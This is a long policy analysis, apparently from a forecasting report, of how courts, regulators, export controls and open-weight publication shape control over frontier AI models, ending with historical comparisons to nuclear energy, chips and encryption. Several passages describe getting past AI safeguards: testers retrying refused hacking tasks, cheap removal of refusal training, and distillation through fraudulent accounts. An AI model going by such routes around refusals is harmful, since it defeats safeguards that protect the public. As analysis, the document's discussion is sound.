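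Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement. Anthropic faced a theoretical maximum of $75 billion for about 500,000 works, many times the money it had. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to retrain its models. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company paid a $450 million installment in August 2026 and owes another by September 2027.

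Anthropic's growth quickly made the settlement easier to pay. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* put the company's annualized revenue at about $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion by June. The $1.5 billion settlement equaled 39 days of revenue at the February rate, 12 days at the June rate and 8 days at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion. If revenue keeps growing like this, a penalty that seems severe when a case begins may be minor by the time the company pays it.

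The case had leverage because it combined a fixed sum per violation with a very large class. An author suing alone could have won at most $150,000 per book, too little to influence the company. The same combination could work for other harms if a legislature set fixed damages for them. At $1,000 a person, for example, a leak affecting 50 million users would expose a lab to a $50 billion claim, giving the lab reason to prevent one.

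Lawsuits can also change a company's conduct before any judge rules. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. About five weeks later, OpenAI introduced parental controls. It may have been planning them already, but the suit and its publicity gave the company a strong reason to hurry. This pressure is much more effective for harms with identifiable victims than for dangers that nobody has suffered yet.

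### Whether model weights are speech

If publishing a model's weights is speech under the First Amendment, a law that limits publication has to meet a much higher standard. No American court has settled the question. Both rulings in the Anthropic case treated the company's advocacy as protected speech, but neither depended on whether Claude itself is protected speech.

The nearest precedents involve computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the license was an unlawful restraint on speech, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding, and the government loosened the rules before a new decision. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected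 speech.

Weights are harder to classify than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. In that respect they resemble a compiled program, which only a machine can use. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and publishing them shares scientific results. A lab could also argue that training a model to answer in a certain way expresses the lab's own values.

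Even if weights are speech, the government could probably regulate some of what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech but found that the law targeted the program's function. Courts ask whether such a rule serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to. A rule against publishing weights that can help build a biological weapon would have a fair chance under that test. Courts would almost certainly strike down a rule against models with unwelcome political opinions.

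Free speech law is stricter when the government requires permission in advance. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, an official who reviews speech before publication must decide quickly, and any final ban needs prompt approval from a court. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot favor their friends. A secret framework for reviewing models, like the one the White House finished in August, could hardly meet those requirements if it were mandatory and model weights counted as speech.

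### Whether an agency can license models without a statute

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Federal administrative law forbids agencies to issue orders or impose penalties without legal authority. Lin applied this rule against the Department of War and against eight agencies and departments that had dropped Claude on the president's instructions. The Supreme Court has also said that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. Whether to require a license for every frontier model would very likely be such a question.

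Courts have less power to review export controls. Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export decisions from most of the usual rules for court review of agencies, including the rule that Lin applied. A lab could still argue that an order violates the Constitution or clearly exceeds the export statute, but these cases are harder to win. Officials who want to stop a release therefore have a good legal reason to call it an export matter, as they did in June 2026.

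Anthropic did not get a court ruling on the June order before the government lifted it. Even if the company had sued on the first day and the case had moved as fast as the one Judge Lin heard, an injunction would have come only a day before the order ended. Bargaining with officials was probably quicker and safer for the company.

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is even harder to challenge, because the company agreed to the government's request. The Supreme Court has ruled, most recently in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), that officials may not use threats against businesses to suppress speech. Lin also treated Hegseth's social media post as a formal act that a court could review, despite the government's objection. So an informal threat can be challenged in court, but a lab that hopes for quick approval of its next model has little reason to sue the officials who review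 it.

### Laws in Europe and the states

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest law on frontier models. Since August 2, 2025, companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

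The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

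The Commission can legally block a model's release in Europe, under published conditions that companies can contest in court. The main weakness of this power is that a company can choose not to release its models there. In 2024 Meta withheld an open-weight model from the EU because it considered the rules there unpredictable. A lab that left would lose a large market, and officials could face anger from European businesses that depend on its models. It is also unclear how far the AI Act covers models that a lab keeps for its own research, which may be its most capable.

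California and New York require less of developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and give it summaries of risks from models they use internally. They may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

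Neither state can stop a release under these laws, but both can hold a lab to promises that would otherwise be voluntary. If a lab ignored its own safety plan, the state's attorney general could sue it.

The states' definition of a frontier model is already becoming outdated. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. By Anthropic's count, most Claude models released in 2026 fell below that. The company's method may differ from the statute's, but if its figures apply, many of the strongest models can reach the public without the safety report that SB 53 requires at release. Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more of them.

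The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The table compares them with Anthropic's $68 billion a year in revenue.

| Payment | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest California penalty per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Largest New York penalty for a repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| *Bartz* settlement | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| Largest EU fine, at 3 percent of that revenue | $2.0 billion | 11 days |

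Revenue overstates what a company like Anthropic can afford, because Anthropic spends more than it earns. Even so, the state penalties are too small to matter unless a violation also damages a company's reputation or helps a private plaintiff prove negligence. Unlike a fixed sum, a penalty set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company.

### Congress and the fight over state laws

Congress could override state AI laws, because federal law prevails when the two conflict, and the industry has asked it to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and other agencies to consider withholding some federal funds. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges that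 the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

Supporters of a federal override argue that fifty sets of rules would burden developers, especially small ones. That argument is weaker against frontier safety laws, because the main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A better argument is that California should not decide national policy on a technology with military uses. But if Congress overrode the state laws without imposing its own duties, it would remove the only binding American safety rules written for frontier models.

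Other bills would add federal power. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit advanced systems to an Energy Department evaluation program before release, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for not complying. That is about half a percent of what Anthropic now earns in a day, so the ban on releasing systems that had not been submitted would matter much more than the penalty.

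Congress has also reacted to the Anthropic case. The post *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a defense bill that, as of July, would bar officials from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. If the rule covered both laws, it would give Anthropic most of what the D.C. Circuit refused, and would protect any other lab that set limits on military use.

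### What would make law a strong lever by 2036

Legislatures can create a veto with public conditions, a form of leverage that executive orders and lawsuits lack. To do this, Congress would have to name an agency that can delay a dangerous release, publish the tests a model must pass, and give a lab a quick appeal to a judge who can see classified evidence. Such a law would also survive a free speech challenge much more easily than the present secret reviews.

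The law should apply to models based on what they can do, or how much they speed up AI research, because thresholds based on computing power are going out of date within a year or two of taking effect. It would also need to cover models that a lab uses only internally. Otherwise a lab could comply fully while its most powerful system worked on the next one without any regulator seeing it.

The agency would need staff who can judge a lab's evidence. This may be the hardest requirement to meet, because the labs pay far more than governments do. Without such staff, the agency would have to rely on the labs' own tests or on rivals' complaints, as officials relied on Amazon's in June. Congress could let the agency pay more than normal government salaries, or fund it with fees from the labs, though fees can make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees.

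New laws often follow disasters. Suppose again that the chance of a serious AI crisis by 2036 is one in three. If the chance of a federal law that lets officials block releases is 80 percent after such a crisis and 30 percent without one, the overall chance is about 47 percent. These inputs are guesses, but the estimate matters because such a law would be the most important change to this lever. A law written hurriedly after a crisis would be more likely to give officials broad powers with few safeguards.

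Without such a law, American courts will mostly keep deciding who may punish a lab and who must be paid, and their rulings will come after the models involved are old. European regulators will still have a veto, but its force will depend on how much the labs want European customers. If automated AI research shortens the time between models to a few weeks, even an injunction that takes 17 days to get could come too late to affect the model it concerns.

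## Open-weight models and the loss of a veto

A judge or an export official can stop a model only while someone who must obey them controls it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, copies spread to people whom no single order can reach, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

### What publishing weights does

Many open-weight models start out closed. The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government bodies that evaluate AI. Until it published the weights, Moonshot could still change the model, block a customer or cancel the plan.

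To publish a model, a lab uploads the files, usually to Hugging Face, with a license that sets conditions on their use. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own chips or rented ones. These copies have no connection to the lab, so it cannot see what users ask, block a dangerous answer or ban an account. If the lab finds a flaw and uploads a corrected version, nobody has to install it. If it deletes the files, people who already have them can upload them again.

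Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes these losses as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is the one safeguard that stays in the files, and people with the weights can often reverse it easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply tried again a few times. Stripping the safeguards from a recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in compute, according to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China.

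The license still gives the lab some power over companies it can identify and sue, but none over an anonymous attacker. In late September and early October, somebody breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker had its own copy of the model, DeepSeek could not have switched it off.

The same permanence attracts honest users. A company that runs its own copy keeps its data private and has a model that no supplier can alter or discontinue. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours of the June order, but no such order could have taken away a model they had downloaded.

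### Who decides whether the next model is public

The "open-weight community" includes people with very different powers. A few companies pay for training. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese developers, mainly Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each has to pay for chips, data, researchers and many experiments before it can release a model.

Many more people adapt and host what those companies release. Adapters train a model further for a special task, shrink it to fit cheaper hardware or remove its refusals. Hugging Face holds more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Hosts run the models on their own servers and charge for access. One of them, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled in late March, according to Cloutier, Kan and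 colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

The users range from hobbyists to large companies and criminals. Most of them never train anything.

Those who adapt, host or use an open-weight model can keep it available indefinitely, but they cannot make the company that paid to train it publish the next one. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models in 2023 but released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an API, according to Epoch AI's model list. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but has not published those of Qwen3-Max or Qwen 3.6 Plus. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and two days later released GPT-5, a much stronger model, without its weights.

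### How far behind the open models are

Using its general capability index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available that day and counted back to the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. An earlier analysis found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

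The method is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up if the model wins in at least 5 percent of simulated resamplings of the benchmark scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

AISI measured hacking ability directly. It gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated networks where they had to carry out a long attack unaided. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), ran its own tests on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and looked for the American model with similar results. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* applied Epoch AI's approach to cyber benchmarks alone. The newest figure comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which used three new simulated networks with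 stronger defenses.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | the best on each day, January to May 2026 | varies | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
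| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | the closed frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

These figures agree fairly well, given how much the testers' methods differed. AISI had found a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed and has since stayed about the same.

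A single benchmark can show no lag. In June, two security firms found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In the broader government tests a few weeks later, it was four to seven months behind.

The true lag is probably longer than the table suggests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The tests also leave out models the labs have not released, such as the one Anthropic described in December. The lag behind released models is the one that matters to an attacker, but a government that wants to know how far ahead the leading labs are needs to count their unreleased models too.

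### What a fixed lag means

How large a difference in ability a lag of a few months represents depends on the pace of progress. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

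The closed frontier's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so an open-weight model six months behind trails by 6 ÷ 3.6 = 1.67 doublings. Its horizon is therefore about 3.2 (2^1.67) times shorter. The table applies this calculation to the roughly 27-hour horizon that the best public models have reached on METR's newer tasks.

| Lag | Doublings | How many times shorter | Open model's horizon if the frontier is at 27 hours |
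|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.11 | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 6 months | 1.67 | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 3.33 | 10.1 | 2.7 hours |

The ratios between models' time horizons are more reliable than the horizons in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but one plausible kind of error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that shifts every model by the same factor doesn't affect the ratio, and a 10 percent change in the doubling time would move the six-month ratio only to between 2.9 and 3.6. A bigger uncertainty is whether lags measured on general or cyber benchmarks also hold for METR's long software tasks.

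If the lag stays at six months, open-weight models would reach 27 hours, the current level of closed models, by June 2027. The closed frontier would then be at about 86 hours. The leading labs would have the same relative lead and a larger lead in hours, but nobody could keep a 27-hour model from the public any longer.

Each ability therefore becomes public one lag after closed models first have it. Faster progress increases the leaders' advantage during the lag but doesn't change that date. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a six-month lag would put open models behind by a factor of ten instead of three, but the 27-hour ability would still be public in June 2027. Even if the lag grew to three years, by 2036 the public would have everything that closed models could do in 2033, provided that someone was still publishing open-weight models.

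A veto over a closed model therefore mainly gives software companies a short time to repair flaws. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

### What could widen or close the lag

Training compute gives the leaders less protection than their budgets suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, about one-eleventh as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index, against GPT-5's 150. It also scored slightly above Grok 4, which Epoch AI thinks took about 86 times as many calculations. The figures for the two American models are speculative, but they fit a common pattern in which the first lab uses a lot of compute to discover what works and later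 labs copy it with less.

A developer can copy a stronger model through distillation, which means sending it a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. According to the House report, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models this way. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of two American models, but they have not proved it, and the company did not respond to Axios.

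Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the Chinese progress comes from distillation, though the House committees attribute "much" of it to distillation. A lag of four to seven months is long enough to distill a released model, but it is also long enough to read the published research and hire people who know the methods. A rival can only distill a model it can query, so if American labs kept their best models internal for a year, the lag would probably grow.

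Running the models is a separate constraint. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so loading one copy takes about 20 of these chips. A Chinese lab short of chips has to divide them between serving customers and running its next experiments. Publishing the weights eases this a little, because foreign hosts then serve foreign customers on their own chips.

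### Why Chinese companies publish, and whether they will continue

A company that is behind gives up less by publishing its model weights than the leader would, because customers would not pay much for its second-best model. Over the period studied in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the gap in ability between the frontier and the best open model roughly halved. In the paper's model, that change roughly doubles the pressure that makes closed models lose value. Businesses that buy AI gain, but the closed labs earn a smaller share of the value they create. For a Chinese follower, taking revenue from American rivals may be part of the attraction of publishing.

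Chinese state policy also favors open models for now. According to the House report, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence," and state funds and subsidized compute allow the leading developers to bear heavy losses. Researchers at a Chinese state academy described a plan to combine cheap exports with ties that make customers stay.

These motives could weaken as the Chinese labs catch up. A lab with the world's best model could sell access to it and would have a reason to keep the weights private. Some Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, and it has many informal ways to tell labs what it wants.

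Safety concerns can also delay publication. In August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, a decision the company made itself, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After those two weeks, nobody had a veto over GLM-5.3, and the controls could offer little protection because users could remove them.

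### American companies and the House report

The House committees published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

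Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had not paid any Chinese developer. Sales figures are therefore a very poor measure of how widely American firms use these models. Anyone who adapts a model can also rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

Low prices explain much of the demand for open-weight models. AISI's attack run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was clearly weaker on that test. The models have also become good enough to be worth using. Cloutier and colleagues write that hardly anybody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

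The committee chairmen, both Republicans, compare the situation with Huawei, the Chinese company whose cheap equipment American phone carriers bought until Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove it. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because a network depends on its supplier for parts and updates, while a copy of Qwen on an American server would keep working if Alibaba cut all ties. Replacing a model also looks easier. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take six months, far less than the years it took to remove Huawei's equipment.

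The chairmen have a better argument about steering. A company that downloads a model also gets the choices the model's developers made in training, and the report says that ordinary tests may miss differences in behavior or security. A developer that publishes a model thus loses its veto but keeps some influence over what every copy does, at least until an adapter trains that influence away. The portions of the report reviewed in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) do not allege that the three companies broke any law. Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times, had called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

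The committees made 12 recommendations (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, require a record of which models a product contains, and build up American open-weight models as an alternative. Building up American models would reduce Chinese influence over American companies, but it would also add to the supply of models that no government, including the American one, can recall.

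### What export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The June order against Anthropic worked because every request for Fable 5 went through systems that the company could turn off, whereas weights on a private computer have no such point of control.

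American officials have the most power over an open-weight model before its weights are published. They can restrict a US lab's transfer of unpublished weights, though a ban on publishing would raise the unsettled question of whether weights are speech. They can also limit the chips that a Chinese lab buys or rents for its next model, which may leave it further behind the frontier.

After a model's weights are published, governments can still act against the companies that host or use it. The US government could forbid American hosts to sell access to GLM-5.3 and use contract terms to keep it out of federal work. Such measures would affect law-abiding customers within days but would barely affect an attacker running a copy on a rented server abroad. Z.ai is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it, but this has not prevented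 anyone from downloading its models for free.

The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models does not yet cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Extending it to them would probably affect only American publishers, but the strongest open models come from China.

### Whether open weights spread power

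Supporters of open weights say that open models keep a few companies and governments from deciding who may use AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

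Others doubt that open weights spread much power, because anyone who wants to run a model at scale still needs chips. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. A university with 1,000 such chips and a copy of an equally good model could run it at about 1/1,700 of that scale. Airbnb has no contract with Alibaba, but it still depends on an American provider to run its copy of Qwen.

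A cloud company or a government that controls chips keeps most of its leverage over uses whose value grows with the number of copies running, such as serving millions of customers or automating AI research. A free model is worth little for these uses without a data center. But controlling chips gives little leverage where a few runs are enough. Someone who can spend $6,000 can get six working Firefox attacks, and no chip supplier would notice an order that small.

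Chips also become a weaker barrier to any given ability over time. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that pattern holds, running a model with a given ability will first take a data center, then a rack of rented chips, and after about a year a good desktop computer.

### The chance that somebody is still publishing in 2036

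The public will have near-frontier models in 2036 only if at least one company can afford to train them and wants to give them away. Suppose there is an even chance that Beijing will have stopped its labs from publishing their best models by then. If it has not, the chance that some company publishes models within a year of the closed frontier might be 80 percent. If it has, the chance that an American or European publisher fills the gap might be 40 percent, perhaps with the government support that the House committees want. Together these guesses give about a 60 percent chance that the public will have near-frontier models.

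In the other 40 percent, governments and labs would regain a veto over new abilities, but not over anything already published. At METR's current doubling time, a year without new releases would leave the remaining open models with a time horizon one-tenth as long as if they had kept pace. The people who adapt them could recover some of that loss, but probably not most of it unless a company paid for the next round of training.

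## How control over earlier technologies moved

Published weights are only one way the first holder of a powerful technology can lose control of it. Governments and companies have lost, shared and regained control of other technologies, and their record gives a rough idea of how often a lead lasts ten years.

### Leung's study of strategic technologies

Leung (2019) argued in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, that states, firms and researchers compete in a predictable pattern over technologies that matter to both the economy and national security, and that the history of earlier technologies can therefore help forecast the politics of AI.

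In this account, the state pays for risky early research and scientists make the breakthroughs. Firms enter once they can see products to sell, and they soon outspend the state. Researchers lose influence as the work shifts from discoveries to products. The state comes to depend on these firms for technology that its military needs, while worrying more about what rivals or terrorists could do with it. Eventually, after an alarming event such as an attack or the rise of a foreign competitor, the state uses its power to make law, which no one else has, to restrict what firms may sell and to whom.

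Leung scored seven technologies on economic value, relevance to security and breadth of use, and chose the three that scored best overall: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, all as they developed in the United States. Nuclear technology scored low on breadth. Microprocessors scored low on security, which is hard to defend now that Washington restricts chip exports for security reasons.

For each case, Leung used laws, speeches, company reports and histories to trace what the three groups wanted, what resources they had and how their relationships changed over several decades. The model made seven predictions about those relationships. By the thesis's own summary, 16 of the 21 results (seven predictions in three cases) matched. In every case, firms took over research funding and the state tightened its limits on their exports. The model did worst in predicting that the public would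 turn against firms that sold to the state and that researchers would fight their employers over ethics, each of which happened in only one case.

The model fit aerospace least well. Aerospace firms could not survive without government contracts, so the state kept its influence for much longer. The overall score somewhat overstates how well the model fits, because Leung refined the model while studying the same three cases.

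Leung predicted that the US government would use export controls against AI firms, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Leung also predicted that firms would split into those willing to work with the military and those that refused, with the refusals coming from a few highly visible companies. This was only partly right, because Anthropic sold Claude to the military but refused two uses of it, and OpenAI, which is at least as visible, took a Pentagon contract within hours of Anthropic's break with the department.

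Leung's third prediction was that AI researchers would lose influence. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon drone-imaging project after more than 4,000 employees protested, but Amazon and Microsoft kept contested government contracts despite similar protests, and Leung expected this to become the norm. In 2023, however, OpenAI's staff forced the return of their chief executive. Researchers may still lose influence as research is automated, a cause the thesis did not consider.

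### Nuclear energy

The US government started with almost complete control of nuclear technology. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, it controlled the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. In January 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb. The Nuclear Museum quotes a member of the commission who thought Congress had never given a peacetime agency such sweeping authority.

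In 1954 Congress gave up some of that control by letting private corporations own and operate nuclear power plants under AEC licenses, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. The AEC had to promote the industry and regulate its safety at the same time, according to *Our History* by the NRC, which later took over the AEC's licensing work.

Companies were slow to build nuclear plants. In 1957 Congress limited their liability for accidents because they would not build without that protection. The government owned the reactor at the first large American nuclear power plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, that December. Private firms could not own nuclear fuel until 1964, eighteen years after the first Atomic Energy Act. The government also remained the country's only producer of enriched uranium, the fuel for nearly all American nuclear plants, until it sold its enrichment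 business in 1998. Utilities had begun buying some enriched uranium from European and Russian suppliers before then.

The US government gave up ownership of the nuclear power industry but kept licensing, all the weapons and, for decades, domestic enrichment. It lost its world monopoly on nuclear weapons much earlier, and against its will, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

### Integrated circuits

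An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working one in 1958. According to *Anteing Up*, Slomovic's 1988 paper for the research organization RAND, the company paid for the work with its own money, though Kilby knew that the military wanted smaller electronics.

Private customers hesitated to use integrated circuits, and IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against them for its new line of computers. The government took the risk instead. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. Apollo used about 200,000 of them at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*.

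Slomovic gives the government's share of the market in each of the following years. The figures for 1962 to 1964 are partly estimates.

| Year | All US shipments | Government purchases | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

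The government bought more chips every year but still lost its dominant position. Its purchases grew 29-fold, while everyone else's went from nothing to $197 million. The government's own orders helped cause this. Large orders lowered the cost of making chips, according to the website History of Computer Communications, and cheaper chips attracted commercial customers.

The military's influence over chipmakers kept weakening. Military and aerospace buyers bought half of all American semiconductors in 1960 and 10 percent in 1979. They wanted chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation and would remain available for decades. Many manufacturers decided this small market was not worth the trouble, and military electronics fell behind commercial ones.

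In 1979 the Pentagon began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) program to catch up. Its cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel refused to take part. The Pentagon wanted to keep the results away from the Soviet Union, while the participating companies, which had invested about $300 million of their own, wanted to sell them commercially. By 1988 the program had produced better chips, but only one military aircraft was receiving them. As a minor customer, the Pentagon could still pay for the chips it wanted but could no longer direct the industry.

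The government had more influence than control over integrated circuits, since it never owned the designs or the factories. Robert Noyce ran the semiconductor business at Fairchild, which competed with Texas Instruments. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, he estimated that $2 million of government money led to about $100 million of research and development, much of it paid for by the companies themselves.

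### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The NSA dominated American research on encryption until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a method that lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The NSA pressed researchers to submit papers for review before publication, but Leung finds that the agency soon realized it could not keep the research secret and turned its attention to companies' products.

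Export law was the US government's strongest tool for controlling encryption. American firms could sell strong encryption at home but generally needed special permission to sell it abroad, which officials seldom gave. Many firms did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker version that they could export everywhere, including at home. The controls therefore weakened the encryption that Americans used too.

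In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to steer the market with the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but let government agents with legal authority obtain the keys. Officials promised looser export rules for products that used it. All but two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were negative, and a researcher at AT&T found a way around the mechanism that gave agents access. The Justice Department bought 9,000 Clipper devices to start the market, and other customers bought fewer than 8,000. A 1996 version, in which private companies would hold the keys, did no better.

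By then foreign customers had plenty of alternatives. An industry group counted 210 encryption products made outside the United States and 288 made inside it, and anyone could download a free program called Pretty Good Privacy. Companies complained that the rules cost them sales without keeping encryption from anybody. The administration relaxed the controls in 1998 and removed most of the remaining limits on retail products in January 2000, about 24 years after the change began. The courts were still considering whether publishing encryption code was protected speech.

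The NSA kept some leverage even then. Some service providers and network operators that the public rarely noticed gave it user data, while companies such as Apple and Google publicly refused. An agency that cannot control a technology may still find a few companies willing to help.

### Oil

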